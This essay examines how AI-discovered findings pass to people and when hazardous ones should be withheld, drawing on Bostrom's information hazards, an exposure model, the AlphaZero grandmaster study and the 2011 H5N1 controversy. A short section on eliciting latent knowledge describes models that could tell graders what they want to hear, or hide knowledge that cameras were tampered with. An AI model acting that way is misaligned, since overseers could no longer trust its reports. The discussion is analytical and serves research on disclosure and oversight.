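# Deciding which machine-discovered knowledge should not be passed on to people

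## How knowledge passes from machines to people, and how true information can do harm

Machine-discovered knowledge is any true and useful finding that an artificial intelligence (AI) system reached before a person did. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions two well-known cases: a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used AI to identify halicin, a new antibiotic compound, and an AI-derived solution settled the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Most such findings are good news. A few could help someone break encryption, attack a computer network or build a weapon, and somebody has to choose whether to publish those, tell a small group or keep quiet. Physicists and biologists have faced that choice for decades, but AI makes it more frequent because the cost of producing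 one more hypothesis is falling towards zero. An AI system may also be using a finding before any person can decide what to do with it.

Under this definition, a chatbot that walks a beginner through a textbook laboratory method has discovered nothing, however dangerous the method. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) showed that language models can let people with limited biological training perform at or above expert level, but this result is mostly about access to expertise that people already had. It is also hard to establish that a machine found something before a person did. An intelligence agency or a criminal group may have had the same finding for years and told nobody, in which case withholding it protects people much less than those withholding it suppose.

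Transfer means putting a finding into a form people can learn and use, whether by explanation, teaching or publication. In a hazard review, which comes before transfer, someone works out whether the finding could do serious harm and who should receive it. The order matters because nobody can take back a published result. Two proposals from 2026 suggest what such a review might involve. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a four-level "disclosure ladder" that reconciles openness with the need to hold some things back, and a procedure for ruling on suspected hazards. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls for institutional review of dual-use research, meaning research done for good ends whose results could also cause harm, and for controls on the release of exceptionally dangerous procedures.

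Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, prefer that the decision come even earlier, before anyone does the work, because a public dispute over a finished result draws attention to it. This is sensible advice for a laboratory planning one experiment, but it is harder to follow with a general-purpose AI system, whose operators may have little idea what a search will find.

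### Where a finding can be

A finding can be in a model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model behaves. It can also be known to the developer's staff, who have read it in the model's output, to a chosen group outside the company, or to the public. The encryption results that Anthropic released in November 2026 went through these stages quickly. Otto reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026) that unreleased Claude models produced them. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the company shared them with several outside cryptographers on 16 November. It made them public on 30 November.

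When knowledge exists only in a model's weights, the developer's staff cannot review it because they do not know they have it, yet the model may already be using it for customers. If the developer has released the weights for anyone to download, the knowledge is in a sense available to the whole world, in a form that nobody can read but every copy of the model can use. It is not obvious whether to call such knowledge secret or public, though for an attacker who only wants the model to perform a task, it may be close to public.

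### The model's answer, and extraction

People can get a finding from a model by asking for it, in the form of an explanation, a proof, a program or a design. They can also extract it from the model's internal workings using interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model and what it has learned. Extraction has worked in at least one harmless case, when researchers took chess concepts out of AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, and taught them to grandmasters. They couldn't ask AlphaZero to explain the concepts because it produces moves and evaluations, not sentences.

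In 2020 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), discussed how a model can use something that no person understands, under the name "inaccessible information". *introduction to inaccessible information* defines the term roughly as anything a model knows that an outsider cannot reliably learn. Christiano's reasoning starts from how training works. A model that learns to predict what a certain woman will say next, for example, is easy to grade by comparing its predictions with what she says. Her words come from her thoughts, so a model that predicts well will probably build up some internal representation of what she is thinking. But nothing in the training rewards a description of those thoughts, and turning the representation into sentences would take extra machinery that prediction doesn't require. The model uses the representation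 to make its predictions, and people see only the predictions. Human intuition is a bit like this. An experienced programmer can tell that a piece of code will be hard to maintain, yet have little to offer as a reason beyond a history of being right.

Further training on questions and answers does not obviously solve the problem. The people grading the answers cannot see her thoughts either, so they reward answers that sound plausible and consistent. A model can score well by reporting what it has inferred or by predicting what the graders want to hear. Training may produce the second kind of model more easily, since it does not need a new way to put hidden facts into words. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the same problem using cameras. A model predicts what the cameras will show, a planner chooses actions whose predicted footage looks good, and some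 of those actions work by tampering with the cameras. The model has the information that the footage is false, but getting it to report this remains an unsolved problem.

It is unclear how far this applies to current language models. Tomašev and colleagues think the situation has improved, because older systems needed special methods to extract what they had learned, whereas language models reason in natural language and can explain their findings to human colleagues. The problem may then be that there are more discoveries than any scientist could study. Their view seems right for proofs and working code, which people can check without trusting the model's explanation. It is less convincing for judgements that a model has built up from millions of examples, and Tomašev and colleagues themselves limit their claim to discoveries that correspond to mechanisms that can be explained.

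A result can be public without people understanding it. After the Navier–Stokes solution, some of the world's leading mathematicians signed a declaration warning that the mass automation of proofs may work against the purpose of mathematics, which is to advance human understanding. An unexplained proof disappoints mathematicians, but an attacker may not mind using a result they don't understand. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, note that some software flaws take very little expertise to exploit with the right code in hand. A hazard review that looked only at explanations could therefore let through a dangerous program or design file because nobody could follow it.

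### How true information does harm

The standard vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose paper *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes false information. It also does not settle what to do about a hazard, so a finding can be an information hazard and still be well worth publishing. Bostrom sorts the hazards by the form in which the information travels, and five of those forms recur in decisions about machine-discovered knowledge.

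A data hazard is a risk that comes from specific data. Bostrom's example is the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, which lets someone who has it skip a great deal of work.

An idea hazard is a general idea that can do harm even without details. The idea of making a bomb from a fission reaction gave a physicist with the right background most of the guidance needed, and after the first such bomb worked, every other government knew that the effort could succeed. This matters for AI because announcing that a model has done something also shows that it can be done.

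An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public. An adversary has to search among countless ways to do harm, and pointing out the potent ones shortens the search. Lewis and colleagues give a historical case. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan took this as a sign that those powers thought the weapons useful, and began its own programme. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* classes its own main result as a potential attention hazard. It reports the result anyway, without operational detail, arguing that withholding it would obscure a fast-changing risk from the people who have to govern it.

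Template hazards arise from imitation. A firm's rivals may copy how it organises its work without ever seeing a document that describes it, and people pick up habits from role models, often without noticing. Leaving out the instructions does little to prevent this, because people can learn from the example itself.

In a signalling hazard, an act causes harm by revealing something about the person who performs it. Bostrom describes how able researchers avoid fields that attract crackpots, for fear of being taken for one, which leaves important questions unstudied. Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, describes a grimmer case. Gidney had helped to publish a zero-knowledge proof for a less resource-intensive quantum attack on a common form of encryption. Such a proof establishes that someone has a valid solution without revealing it, but anyone prepared to use violence then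 knows whom to threaten.

One finding can pose several of these hazards at once. Withholding the details of an attack addresses the data hazard and perhaps nothing else. Announcing that the attack exists already reveals the idea, and visibly hiding the details draws attention to them, since an adversary may reasonably infer that they are valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

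### The presumption of openness

Most scientists and many governments presume that findings should be public and that anyone who wants to withhold one must justify doing so. The sociologist Robert Merton, whom Navaie cites, counted the open sharing of results among the basic norms of science. Lewis and colleagues cite a 1985 United States policy that the products of fundamental research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and the German constitution, which protects freedom of research.

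Part of the reason is that knowledge is useful. Bostrom catalogues several dozen ways knowledge can hurt people, but still allows that society may invest too little in gathering and spreading it, and that ignorance is often the greater danger. Shevlane and Dafoe list benefits unrelated to security, including economic growth, civilian control of science and some ability for outsiders to see what laboratories are doing, and say that these may outweigh a real increase in misuse.

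Openness can help with security too. In 2001 Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations reported that a modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice. The finding raised worries about smallpox, a related virus. Some experts thought the paper should never have been published. Others, as Lewis and colleagues recount, thought it helped the field by showing that a vaccine alone would not be enough and by prompting work on drugs. The Australian government leaned towards publication partly because it was concerned that another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising the possible consequences.

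Secrecy also makes the risks harder to measure. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers measuring how much AI helps with biological or chemical weapons face legal limits and information hazards, so they often test harmless substitute tasks, such as making pharmaceuticals. Much of the other relevant data is classified. As a result, any decision to withhold knowledge would have to rest on very uncertain estimates of the danger.

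Secrecy can serve the interests of those who keep the secrets. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz on insiders whose power comes chiefly from access to secrets and who see publication as a threat to national security. An AI company also has commercial reasons to keep a finding to itself, and outsiders may be unable to tell those reasons from concern for safety. Bostrom also describes a "norm hazard", in which each convenient exception may weaken the fragile habit of truthful reporting.

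These reasons do not show that every finding should be released. Lewis and colleagues set a higher bar for the mousepox result than for lesser hazards, because a vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilisation. The reasons support a burden of proof, and whether a given finding meets it depends mainly on how long a fix takes and how soon somebody else will find the same thing, which the general arguments leave out.

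### A worked model of exposure

The following model is illustrative, and its numbers are hypothetical. Suppose an AI system finds a way to attack something that many people rely on. Defenders working in secret need 36 months to put a fix in place. If the finding is public, the fix takes 18 months because more people work on it and users feel more urgency. "Exposure" is the number of months in which attackers have the finding and the fix is not yet in place. "Rediscovery time" is how long it takes others, including attackers, to discover a secret finding independently.

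Publication gives attackers the finding on the first day, and exposure lasts 18 months. Under secrecy, exposure begins only when attackers rediscover the finding and ends at month 36. Secrecy therefore leads to 34 months of exposure if rediscovery takes 2 months, almost twice as long as under publication, but only 6 months, a third as long, if rediscovery takes 30. The two policies lead to equal exposure if rediscovery takes 18 months.

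That break-even figure is 36 minus 18, the number of months that publication takes off the fix. It matches the 18 months of exposure after publication only because of the numbers chosen. If publication shortened the fix only to 30 months, the break-even point would drop to 6 months, and secrecy would be the better policy for anything that takes others longer than that to find.

The other option is a warning without details, in which the holder announces that an attack exists and how serious it is but withholds the method. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* describes how the company tried this by publishing estimates of the resources the attack would need, with a zero-knowledge proof to support them. A warning can speed up the fix, because defenders know they have to act, but it can also speed up rediscovery. According to Gidney,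 this is because publicity brings many more people to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists is sometimes most of what a solver needs. Another researcher matched the withheld circuits in about two months, but it is hard to tell how much the warning contributed, because the Google team's earlier papers already contained the key ideas.

Suppose, then, that a warning brings the fix down to 24 months and halves the rediscovery time. Exposure in months would be:

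| Rediscovery time without a warning | Publish | Keep secret | Warn without details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 34 | 23 |
| 12 | 18 | 24 | 18 |
| 18 | 18 | 18 | 15 |
| 24 | 18 | 12 | 12 |
| 30 | 18 | 6 | 9 |

On these numbers, the warning is the best policy when rediscovery would take between 12 and 24 months. Below that range the holder might as well publish, and above it silence is safer. More generally, a warning is better than silence if it shortens the time to a fix by more than it shortens the time to rediscovery, but the holder has to guess both effects in advance.

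Computer security already has formal models of this kind. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, a social planner chooses how long a vendor gets to fix a flaw before the public hears of it, and the vendor's speed depends on that choice. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, found that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch a flaw, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. These results give some support, for software, to the assumption that publication speeds up a fix. They don't show that it would save 18 months, or that it would speed up fixes that involve replacing hardware or developing a drug.

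The model also assumes that attackers can act at once, but they often need skill, money or equipment that the finding does not supply. If attackers needed 12 months to prepare, exposure after publication would fall from 18 months to 6. Under secrecy, it would fall from 34 months to 22 if rediscovery takes 2 months, and from 6 months to zero if rediscovery takes 30. The break-even point would stay at 18 months. If attackers needed more than 18 months, publication would cause no exposure, since defenders would finish first. This may be true of an attack that requires a large quantum computer while nobody has one, and the argument would then be about when such a computer will arrive.

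The assumption that harm per month is constant is weaker, and it tilts the model towards publishing. Rediscovery may give a finding to only one capable group, while publication gives it to everyone. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps people who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. If a month of exposure after publication did twice the harm of a month after rediscovery, the 18 months after publication would do as much harm as 36 months after rediscovery. Secrecy would then be the better choice even when rediscovery takes only 2 months.

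Exposure also depends on what the rediscoverer does. The figure of 34 months assumes that an attacker finds the flaw after 2 months and says nothing. If an honest researcher finds it then and publishes, defenders still have 34 months of work left at the pace secrecy allows, but publication doubles that pace and they finish in 17. Total exposure is then slightly less than if the original holder had published on the first day. The case for immediate publication therefore depends on secret rediscovery, which nobody can observe. The original holder also doesn't control the outcome, because any group that reaches the finding can release it alone, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

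Finally, the model assumes that a fix exists. Without one, exposure never ends under any policy, and a warning only makes it start sooner. Secrecy delays exposure until rediscovery, so it is always better than publishing today by the length of that delay, and there is no break-even point. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of uranium enrichment in the 1960s. Publishing the engineering would have helped India and Pakistan to destroy each other's cities but done almost nothing to protect those cities, because the design of a centrifuge does not help anyone to build a better bunker. Some cases fall between this one and ordinary software because a fix exists but is hard to spread. In 2003, for example, a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from a single ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace master-keyed locks, building by building.

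People can be wrong about whether a fix exists, however, and secrecy makes the mistake harder to catch. In 2013 researchers reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence, and the journal agreed on the grounds that no antitoxin to it existed. According to Lewis and colleagues, the decision also limited how many groups could work on a countermeasure. When other laboratories eventually received the bacterium and tested it, their results contradicted the original report on both how different the sequence was and whether existing antitoxins worked.

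## Chess concepts taken from AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters

Chess is a safe subject for studying how knowledge passes from a machine to people. Playing strength is easy to measure, experts have analyzed the game for centuries, and a new chess idea harms nobody. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers found many human concepts in its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses and people don't have, and taught some of them to four grandmasters. This work, first circulated in 2023, is probably the clearest harmless example of extracting knowledge from a machine and then teaching it to people.

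### Finding a concept that has no name

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning in a given position, with a search procedure that uses those estimates to explore how play might continue. As the network processes a position, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. One layer in the study produces 16,384 of them.

Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a direction in the space of these activations, meaning a list of weights, one for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. The method assumes that the network encodes concepts linearly. Work on other networks gives this assumption a good deal of support, but the method will miss any concept that AlphaZero encodes differently.

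The weights come from AlphaZero's own preferences. For a given position, the search produces one continuation that it rates best and others that it rates lower. If some concept explains the preference, the better line should score higher on it at every step. The method therefore looks for the simplest list of weights that satisfies this condition:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

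Here v is the list of weights, z⁺ₜ is the list of activations after t moves of the better line, and z⁻ₜ is the same for the worse line. The quantity ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights, and keeping it small pushes most of them to zero. (A list made up entirely of zeros would satisfy the inequality as written, so a working version needs some margin.)

A hypothetical layer has only three activations, which are 4, 1 and 7 on the better line and 4, 3 and 2 on the worse one. Weights of 0, 0 and 1 give the two lines scores of 7 and 2. Weights of 1, −1 and 1 also work, giving 10 and 3, but their absolute values add up to 3 instead of 1, so the method selects the first, simpler list.

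For good plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality. They discard pairs of lines that AlphaZero rates about equally, since the choice between them may be arbitrary. They also add worse lines that branch off a move or two later, which leaves fewer directions that fit by accident. To steer the search towards advanced ideas, they use positions where two versions of AlphaZero of similar strength disagree about the best move.

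### Filtering for teachability and novelty

This procedure yields many directions, most of which are not useful for teaching. Some correspond to ideas that players already know, and others fit only one position.

The researchers test whether a concept is teachable by trying to teach it to a weaker network. They first collect prototypes, which are other positions where the same weights separate the better line from the worse one. They then take an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved partway through training, that picks the same move as the finished version in fewer than one in five of these positions. They train it to imitate the finished version on some of the prototypes and test it on the rest. Requiring the earlier version to agree so rarely with the finished one removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

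Any lesson from a stronger player might help a weaker one, so the researchers also trained pupils on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Those pupils improved much less than the ones that studied prototypes. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, the pupils that studied prototypes reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training iterations of self-play.

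The novelty filter compares AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters. The researchers fed 17,184 positions through the network and counted the independent directions in its activations. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857, which suggests that AlphaZero's play has something human play lacks. They then tried to rebuild each concept from the main directions in the human games and from the same number of main directions in AlphaZero's. A concept passed if the AlphaZero version was more accurate for every number of directions they tried. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability filter. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 survived the teachability filter and 17 or 18 survived both.

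"Novel" here means absent from a sample of recorded games, as far as AlphaZero's network can represent them. A grandmaster might already know a "novel" idea but never have had a chance to play it. The gap between what people know and what they have published could be much wider in a field with secret research programmes.

### Teaching the grandmasters

All four players had held a world championship title. Each worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first solved puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles drawn from the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to or described the concepts in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

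| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Schut and colleagues give the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would fit 7 out of 16. Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

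One puzzle illustrates what the grandmasters were learning. White can put a bishop on a natural square at once, which is what the grandmaster did. AlphaZero first moves it two squares further, lets Black chase it away with a pawn, and only then retreats to the natural square. The bishop ends up in the same place, but the pawn's advance has weakened the shelter of Black's king. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

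The evidence that the players learned particular concepts is fairly weak. The study had four participants and no comparison group. The players may have learned only to distrust the natural move, which would help with any puzzle chosen for being unnatural, or they may have got used to the format. The researchers acknowledge that priming is possible, but think such strong players are less prone to it because they look for hidden ideas anyway. Randomly dividing the puzzles between the phases guards against the second set being systematically easier, but with four puzzles per concept, luck could still matter a good deal.

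The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because thirteen concepts with the published mix of gains and losses would give an ordinary standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement is probably real but less certain than the paper implies. The study had a control for the network pupils but, a little oddly, not for the grandmasters. Showing some of them AlphaZero's solutions to random positions would have helped to determine whether the others had learned the concepts or only practised thinking like AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept.

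### What Go players learned from AlphaGo

Go provides much more evidence, though nobody set out to teach the players. In March 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier Google DeepMind program, beat the champion Lee Sedol, partly with moves that experts found bizarre. The most famous was move 37 of the second game. AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*.

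Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a program much stronger than any person, to score each move by how much it reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the best move available. The quality of play was fairly flat for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016–2017. Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game.

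Shin and colleagues estimate that before strong programs arrived, a new move, one that took the game beyond recorded play, scored about 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves. Afterwards, the gap shrank to about 0.09 points.

Players seem to have learned something more general than a list of moves. They could have achieved much of the improvement by memorising the computer's moves, and they certainly memorised some. But their play also improved among the roughly 60% of moves that differ from KataGo's choice, and in replies to an opponent who had just departed from the computer's line. It improved after move 20 too, by which point 99% of games have reached a sequence nobody has played before.

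These data are historical, and other things changed in Go during those years. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment in which players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new software, did not improve significantly, while their peers outside did. The same review reports that move quality began to rise when a free program came out in early 2017, and that younger players gained more. So the software probably improved play more than watching the match did. People still learned only a small part of what the programs can do. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, a rating of 5,185 and notes that no human has passed 3,900.

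Players worked out the concepts from these programs' moves, without anyone extracting them, naming them or deciding to teach them. If the subject had been dangerous, a review of extracted concepts would have had nothing to examine, and the decision to release the software would have determined whether people could learn them.

### Where a hazard review would fit

Neither of the chess filters tests for harm, because chess gave no reason to. In a dangerous subject, the same filters would make harm more likely, since they keep only findings that people lack and that a learner can pick up quickly from examples. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* revives a standard from the computer scientist Donald Michie, who in 1988 called a machine learner "ultra-strong" if it can pass on what it has learned in a form that people can use. The strongest test would be whether scientists can solve problems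 after the lesson that they couldn't solve before. The grandmasters' rising scores count as success by that standard, but in work on pathogens the same rise would measure how much the lesson had helped a potential attacker.

The best time for a hazard review is after the filters have identified a concept and before anyone shows its prototypes to a person. By then the researchers have cut 1,000 candidates to fewer than 20, so a reviewer could look at each one. Each concept is still a list of several thousand numbers that people can't learn from. A later review would be too late to withhold the concept, because grandmasters who have studied AlphaZero's solutions can't be made to forget them.

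Some of the knowledge may spread before the review. The researchers running the study will usually look at some prototypes themselves, and the teachability test passes the skill to a second network. This hardly matters if that network stays in the laboratory with its stronger teacher, but a laboratory that planned to release it would need to hold the review earlier.

### Judging a concept without learning it

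A reviewer may have to learn a concept in order to judge it, and the review would then pass the concept on to a person. The chess study suggests that this difficulty is real. Its method produces no written description of a concept, and Schut and colleagues, who found the concepts and chose the examples, warn that their own descriptions may not capture them. They concede that it isn't immediately clear what unites the two puzzles they discuss at most length. Someone reviewing those puzzles for hazards would need to be a very strong player and might still misunderstand the concept.

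The problem may get worse as systems improve. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different chess network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which account for its better play.

A reviewer could avoid part of the difficulty by judging a concept by its effects, which would mean training a pupil network on the prototypes, testing it on tasks that would signal danger, and reading only the scores. The chess researchers did something similar when they tested concept-trained pupils on random positions and found that those scores improved too. The test would probably err on the side of caution, since a network could learn all thirteen concepts but the grandmasters improved on only eight. However, somebody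 has to think of the dangerous task beforehand, and the laboratory has to build a network with a sharpened version of the skill it is worried about.

Another option is to check which known concepts a new one is linked to. Schut and colleagues drew a graph linking one of their discoveries to concepts that people had already labelled, and found connections with controlling space and recapturing pieces. In biology, a strong link to a known mechanism of toxicity would be reason enough to stop and investigate. But a concept with few links to known ones would get little scrutiny this way, and the novelty filter favours such concepts.

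Recognising what a finding does is also easier than producing it, which helps reviewers. After seeing AlphaZero's solution, one of the grandmasters called it a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". A reviewer who learns that a design defeats an existing treatment has a reason to withhold the design, even without knowing how it works.

All of these methods are better at finding reasons to withhold a concept than at showing that one is safe, because a good score on a danger test may mean only that the test was the wrong one. If a concept passes every indirect check and nobody understands it, someone may have to take the risk of learning it before it is passed on to others. The reviewer's difficulty is therefore real, but it applies mainly to approvals, and a laboratory can limit the exposure to a few people.

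### Microscope AI

The chess study resembles a small version of an older proposal by Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, to use machine learning as a microscope. Evan Hubinger set out the idea in 2019 in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. Developers would train a model to predict data, inspect it to find out what it had learned, and use those insights to decide what to do themselves, instead of building an agent that acts in the world. In Olah's example, a microscope applied to Google Translate would give people access to all the knowledge of language implicit in the system, beyond the translations an ordinary user gets.

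Microscope AI is attractive because a model that takes no actions has fewer ways to cause an accident. Olah doubted that microscopes could compete commercially with agents, though a group with a large lead over its rivals might be able to rely on them for a while. Olah also expected models' concepts to become clearer as the models approached human ability, then increasingly alien as they surpassed it. The chess results are mildly encouraging because the best human players could learn a few superhuman ideas, but they provide little evidence about concepts that no human expert could learn.

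The microscope AI proposal doesn't address whether what people learn through the microscope is safe to know. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, which includes microscope AI, judges each proposal on whether the training objective is the right one, whether the model ends up pursuing it, and whether the approach can compete in cost and performance. A microscope trained on virology data could meet all of these criteria and still show its users how to make a virus more dangerous. The 2019 account does discuss how insight could do harm by speeding up AI development, but that concern belongs to the debate over publishing interpretability research.

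The omission is more serious for microscope AI than for most designs, because its entire product is knowledge for people to learn. The danger shifts from what the model might do to what its users might do. But unlike a deployed agent, microscope AI leaves a gap between discovery and use, when people can review the knowledge for hazards.

### Teaching by conversation

People can now ask a language model to teach them what it knows instead of examining its internals. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model should actively help people understand it during a conversation, keeping track of what the learner knows and where they are confused. Been Kim also worked on the chess study, which the paper imagines continuing with a version of AlphaZero that could talk. It would find out that a player understands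 sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvres, and then set puzzles just beyond what the player can manage alone.

Some of the concepts a machine taught would have no name in any human language. Kim and colleagues point to work on adding new words to a model's vocabulary, each standing for one of the machine's concepts, so that a person can ask about the concept directly. An examiner could test whether the lesson had worked by asking the learner to predict how the machine would classify new examples or, where that wasn't possible, by checking whether the learner had got better at the task.

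The paper is a proposal, and its examples are hypothetical. It acknowledges that the method depends on a cooperative model and may miss important behaviour in a deceptive one, so it suits teaching better than safety-critical inspection. It also acknowledges that models often can't explain why they behave as they do, and that the method is hard to evaluate because the learner's replies shape the lesson and no two people get the same one.

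More recent work supports this. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that models can now justify their actions in English, which makes learning from superhuman systems easier than it was with AlphaGo. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends that AI systems that do research fit their teaching to what the recipient already knows.

Good teaching through conversation would remove the convenient point for a hazard review. In the chess study, a concept existed as a list of numbers before any player saw it, so someone could have stopped the process there. In a conversation, the model may identify an idea and teach it within a few sentences, to a person whose skills it has just assessed. Kim and colleagues suggest asking the model for a written summary at the end, but a reviewer could read it only after the person had learned the idea. To review earlier, a developer would have to restrict subjects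 in advance or check the model's replies before the learner saw them.

Giving a new concept its own word might help a little, because a reviewer could then ask the model what a person could do with the concept without learning the concept itself. But the answer would be only as reliable as the model is honest, and training on human judgements may not make it honest if Christiano is right about inaccessible information.

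## The 2011 bird flu experiments and the review rules that followed

In the chess study, a reviewer could have stepped in while each concept was still a list of numbers. In the best-documented attempt to withhold part of a scientific result, the reviewers stepped in only after the experiments were over and the papers had been submitted to journals. Human researchers had produced that result, which concerned H5N1, a strain of bird flu that seldom infects people but has killed a large share of those known to have caught it.

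Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had each altered the bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded the work. By October 2011, Fouchier's group had submitted its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's had submitted its paper to *Nature*.

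### The request to leave out the methods

That autumn the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of experts that advises the US government, read both manuscripts. Its members thought the main result important because nobody had known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals, and health officials had reason to want the answer. But the board also thought the details would let others make such a virus. In December 2011 it recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without those details.

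In Bostrom's terms, the board accepted an idea hazard to avoid a data hazard. This is a sensible trade if outsiders would need a long time to work out the missing details. The board's later report, *Findings and Recommendations* (NSABB, 2012), gives some reason to doubt that they would, since it says that both groups had used well-known techniques and that other laboratories were likely to consider similar experiments. Rediscovery time may therefore have been short for a skilled virology laboratory, though a less skilled group would still have gained a lot from the full text.

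The board could only advise. The Hindu's *‘Lab-created H5N1 viruses removed natural barriers’* (2012) reported that its members first explained their reasons publicly on 2 February 2012, in two articles in *Nature*. Meanwhile, leading flu researchers agreed to pause experiments of this kind. The pause lasted about a year, until 40 of them declared it over, according to CIDRAP's *NIH panel supports stronger safeguards for H5N1 research*.

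### No way to send the details to the right people

The request made sense only if the missing details could still reach the people who needed them, such as the laboratories that track flu in birds and the officials who choose vaccine strains. Nobody had a system for doing that. In March 2012 the board's members disagreed about much else, but all agreed that one was critically needed, and they noted that many of the obstacles were legal.

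Nobody had a system ready for sharing the text only with approved laboratories, and one would have been hard to set up. Someone would have had to decide which laboratories qualified, including many in countries where H5N1 was circulating and where US law does not apply. They would also have had to vet the staff, bind them to secrecy under agreements that a local court would enforce, and keep the text safe on every recipient's computers. Adding recipients would have made a leak more likely, but refusing them would have left some health services without the information and possibly resentful. The board worried that foreign partners might conclude that the United States was censoring useful health information and become less willing to cooperate.

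Without controlled access, leaving out the methods meant keeping them from everyone who couldn't reconstruct them. That arguably restricts the wrong people, since a well-equipped weapons programme is more likely to reconstruct a method than a provincial animal-health laboratory.

### The reversal

At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, the researchers presented unpublished data and clarified their findings. Both groups then revised their papers. The US health department called the board back on 29 and 30 March for a closed session that included a classified briefing. The board voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some further scientific clarifications.

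The two sides disagreed first about whether the mutations in the papers produced a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The majority concluded that they did not appear to. The six dissenters concluded that Fouchier's did, and that some of the modified viruses seemed as dangerous as the natural strain they came from. The dissenters were less worried about Kawaoka's paper because it involved less virulent strains.

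They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority thought that knowing the mutations could help surveillance teams judge which strains in the field were becoming dangerous, and could inform decisions about vaccine stockpiles. The dissenters replied that the virus might evolve quite differently in nature, so watching for the laboratory mutations could distract people from more important ones. They added that surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

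The 12 to 6 vote is discouraging for anyone who hopes a hazard review will settle whether a finding is dangerous. Eighteen experts had the full manuscripts, the authors in the room, secret intelligence and several months, and a third of them still thought the majority had misjudged what the paper would enable. Reviewers of a machine-discovered finding might have much less information, and perhaps no one who could explain why it works.

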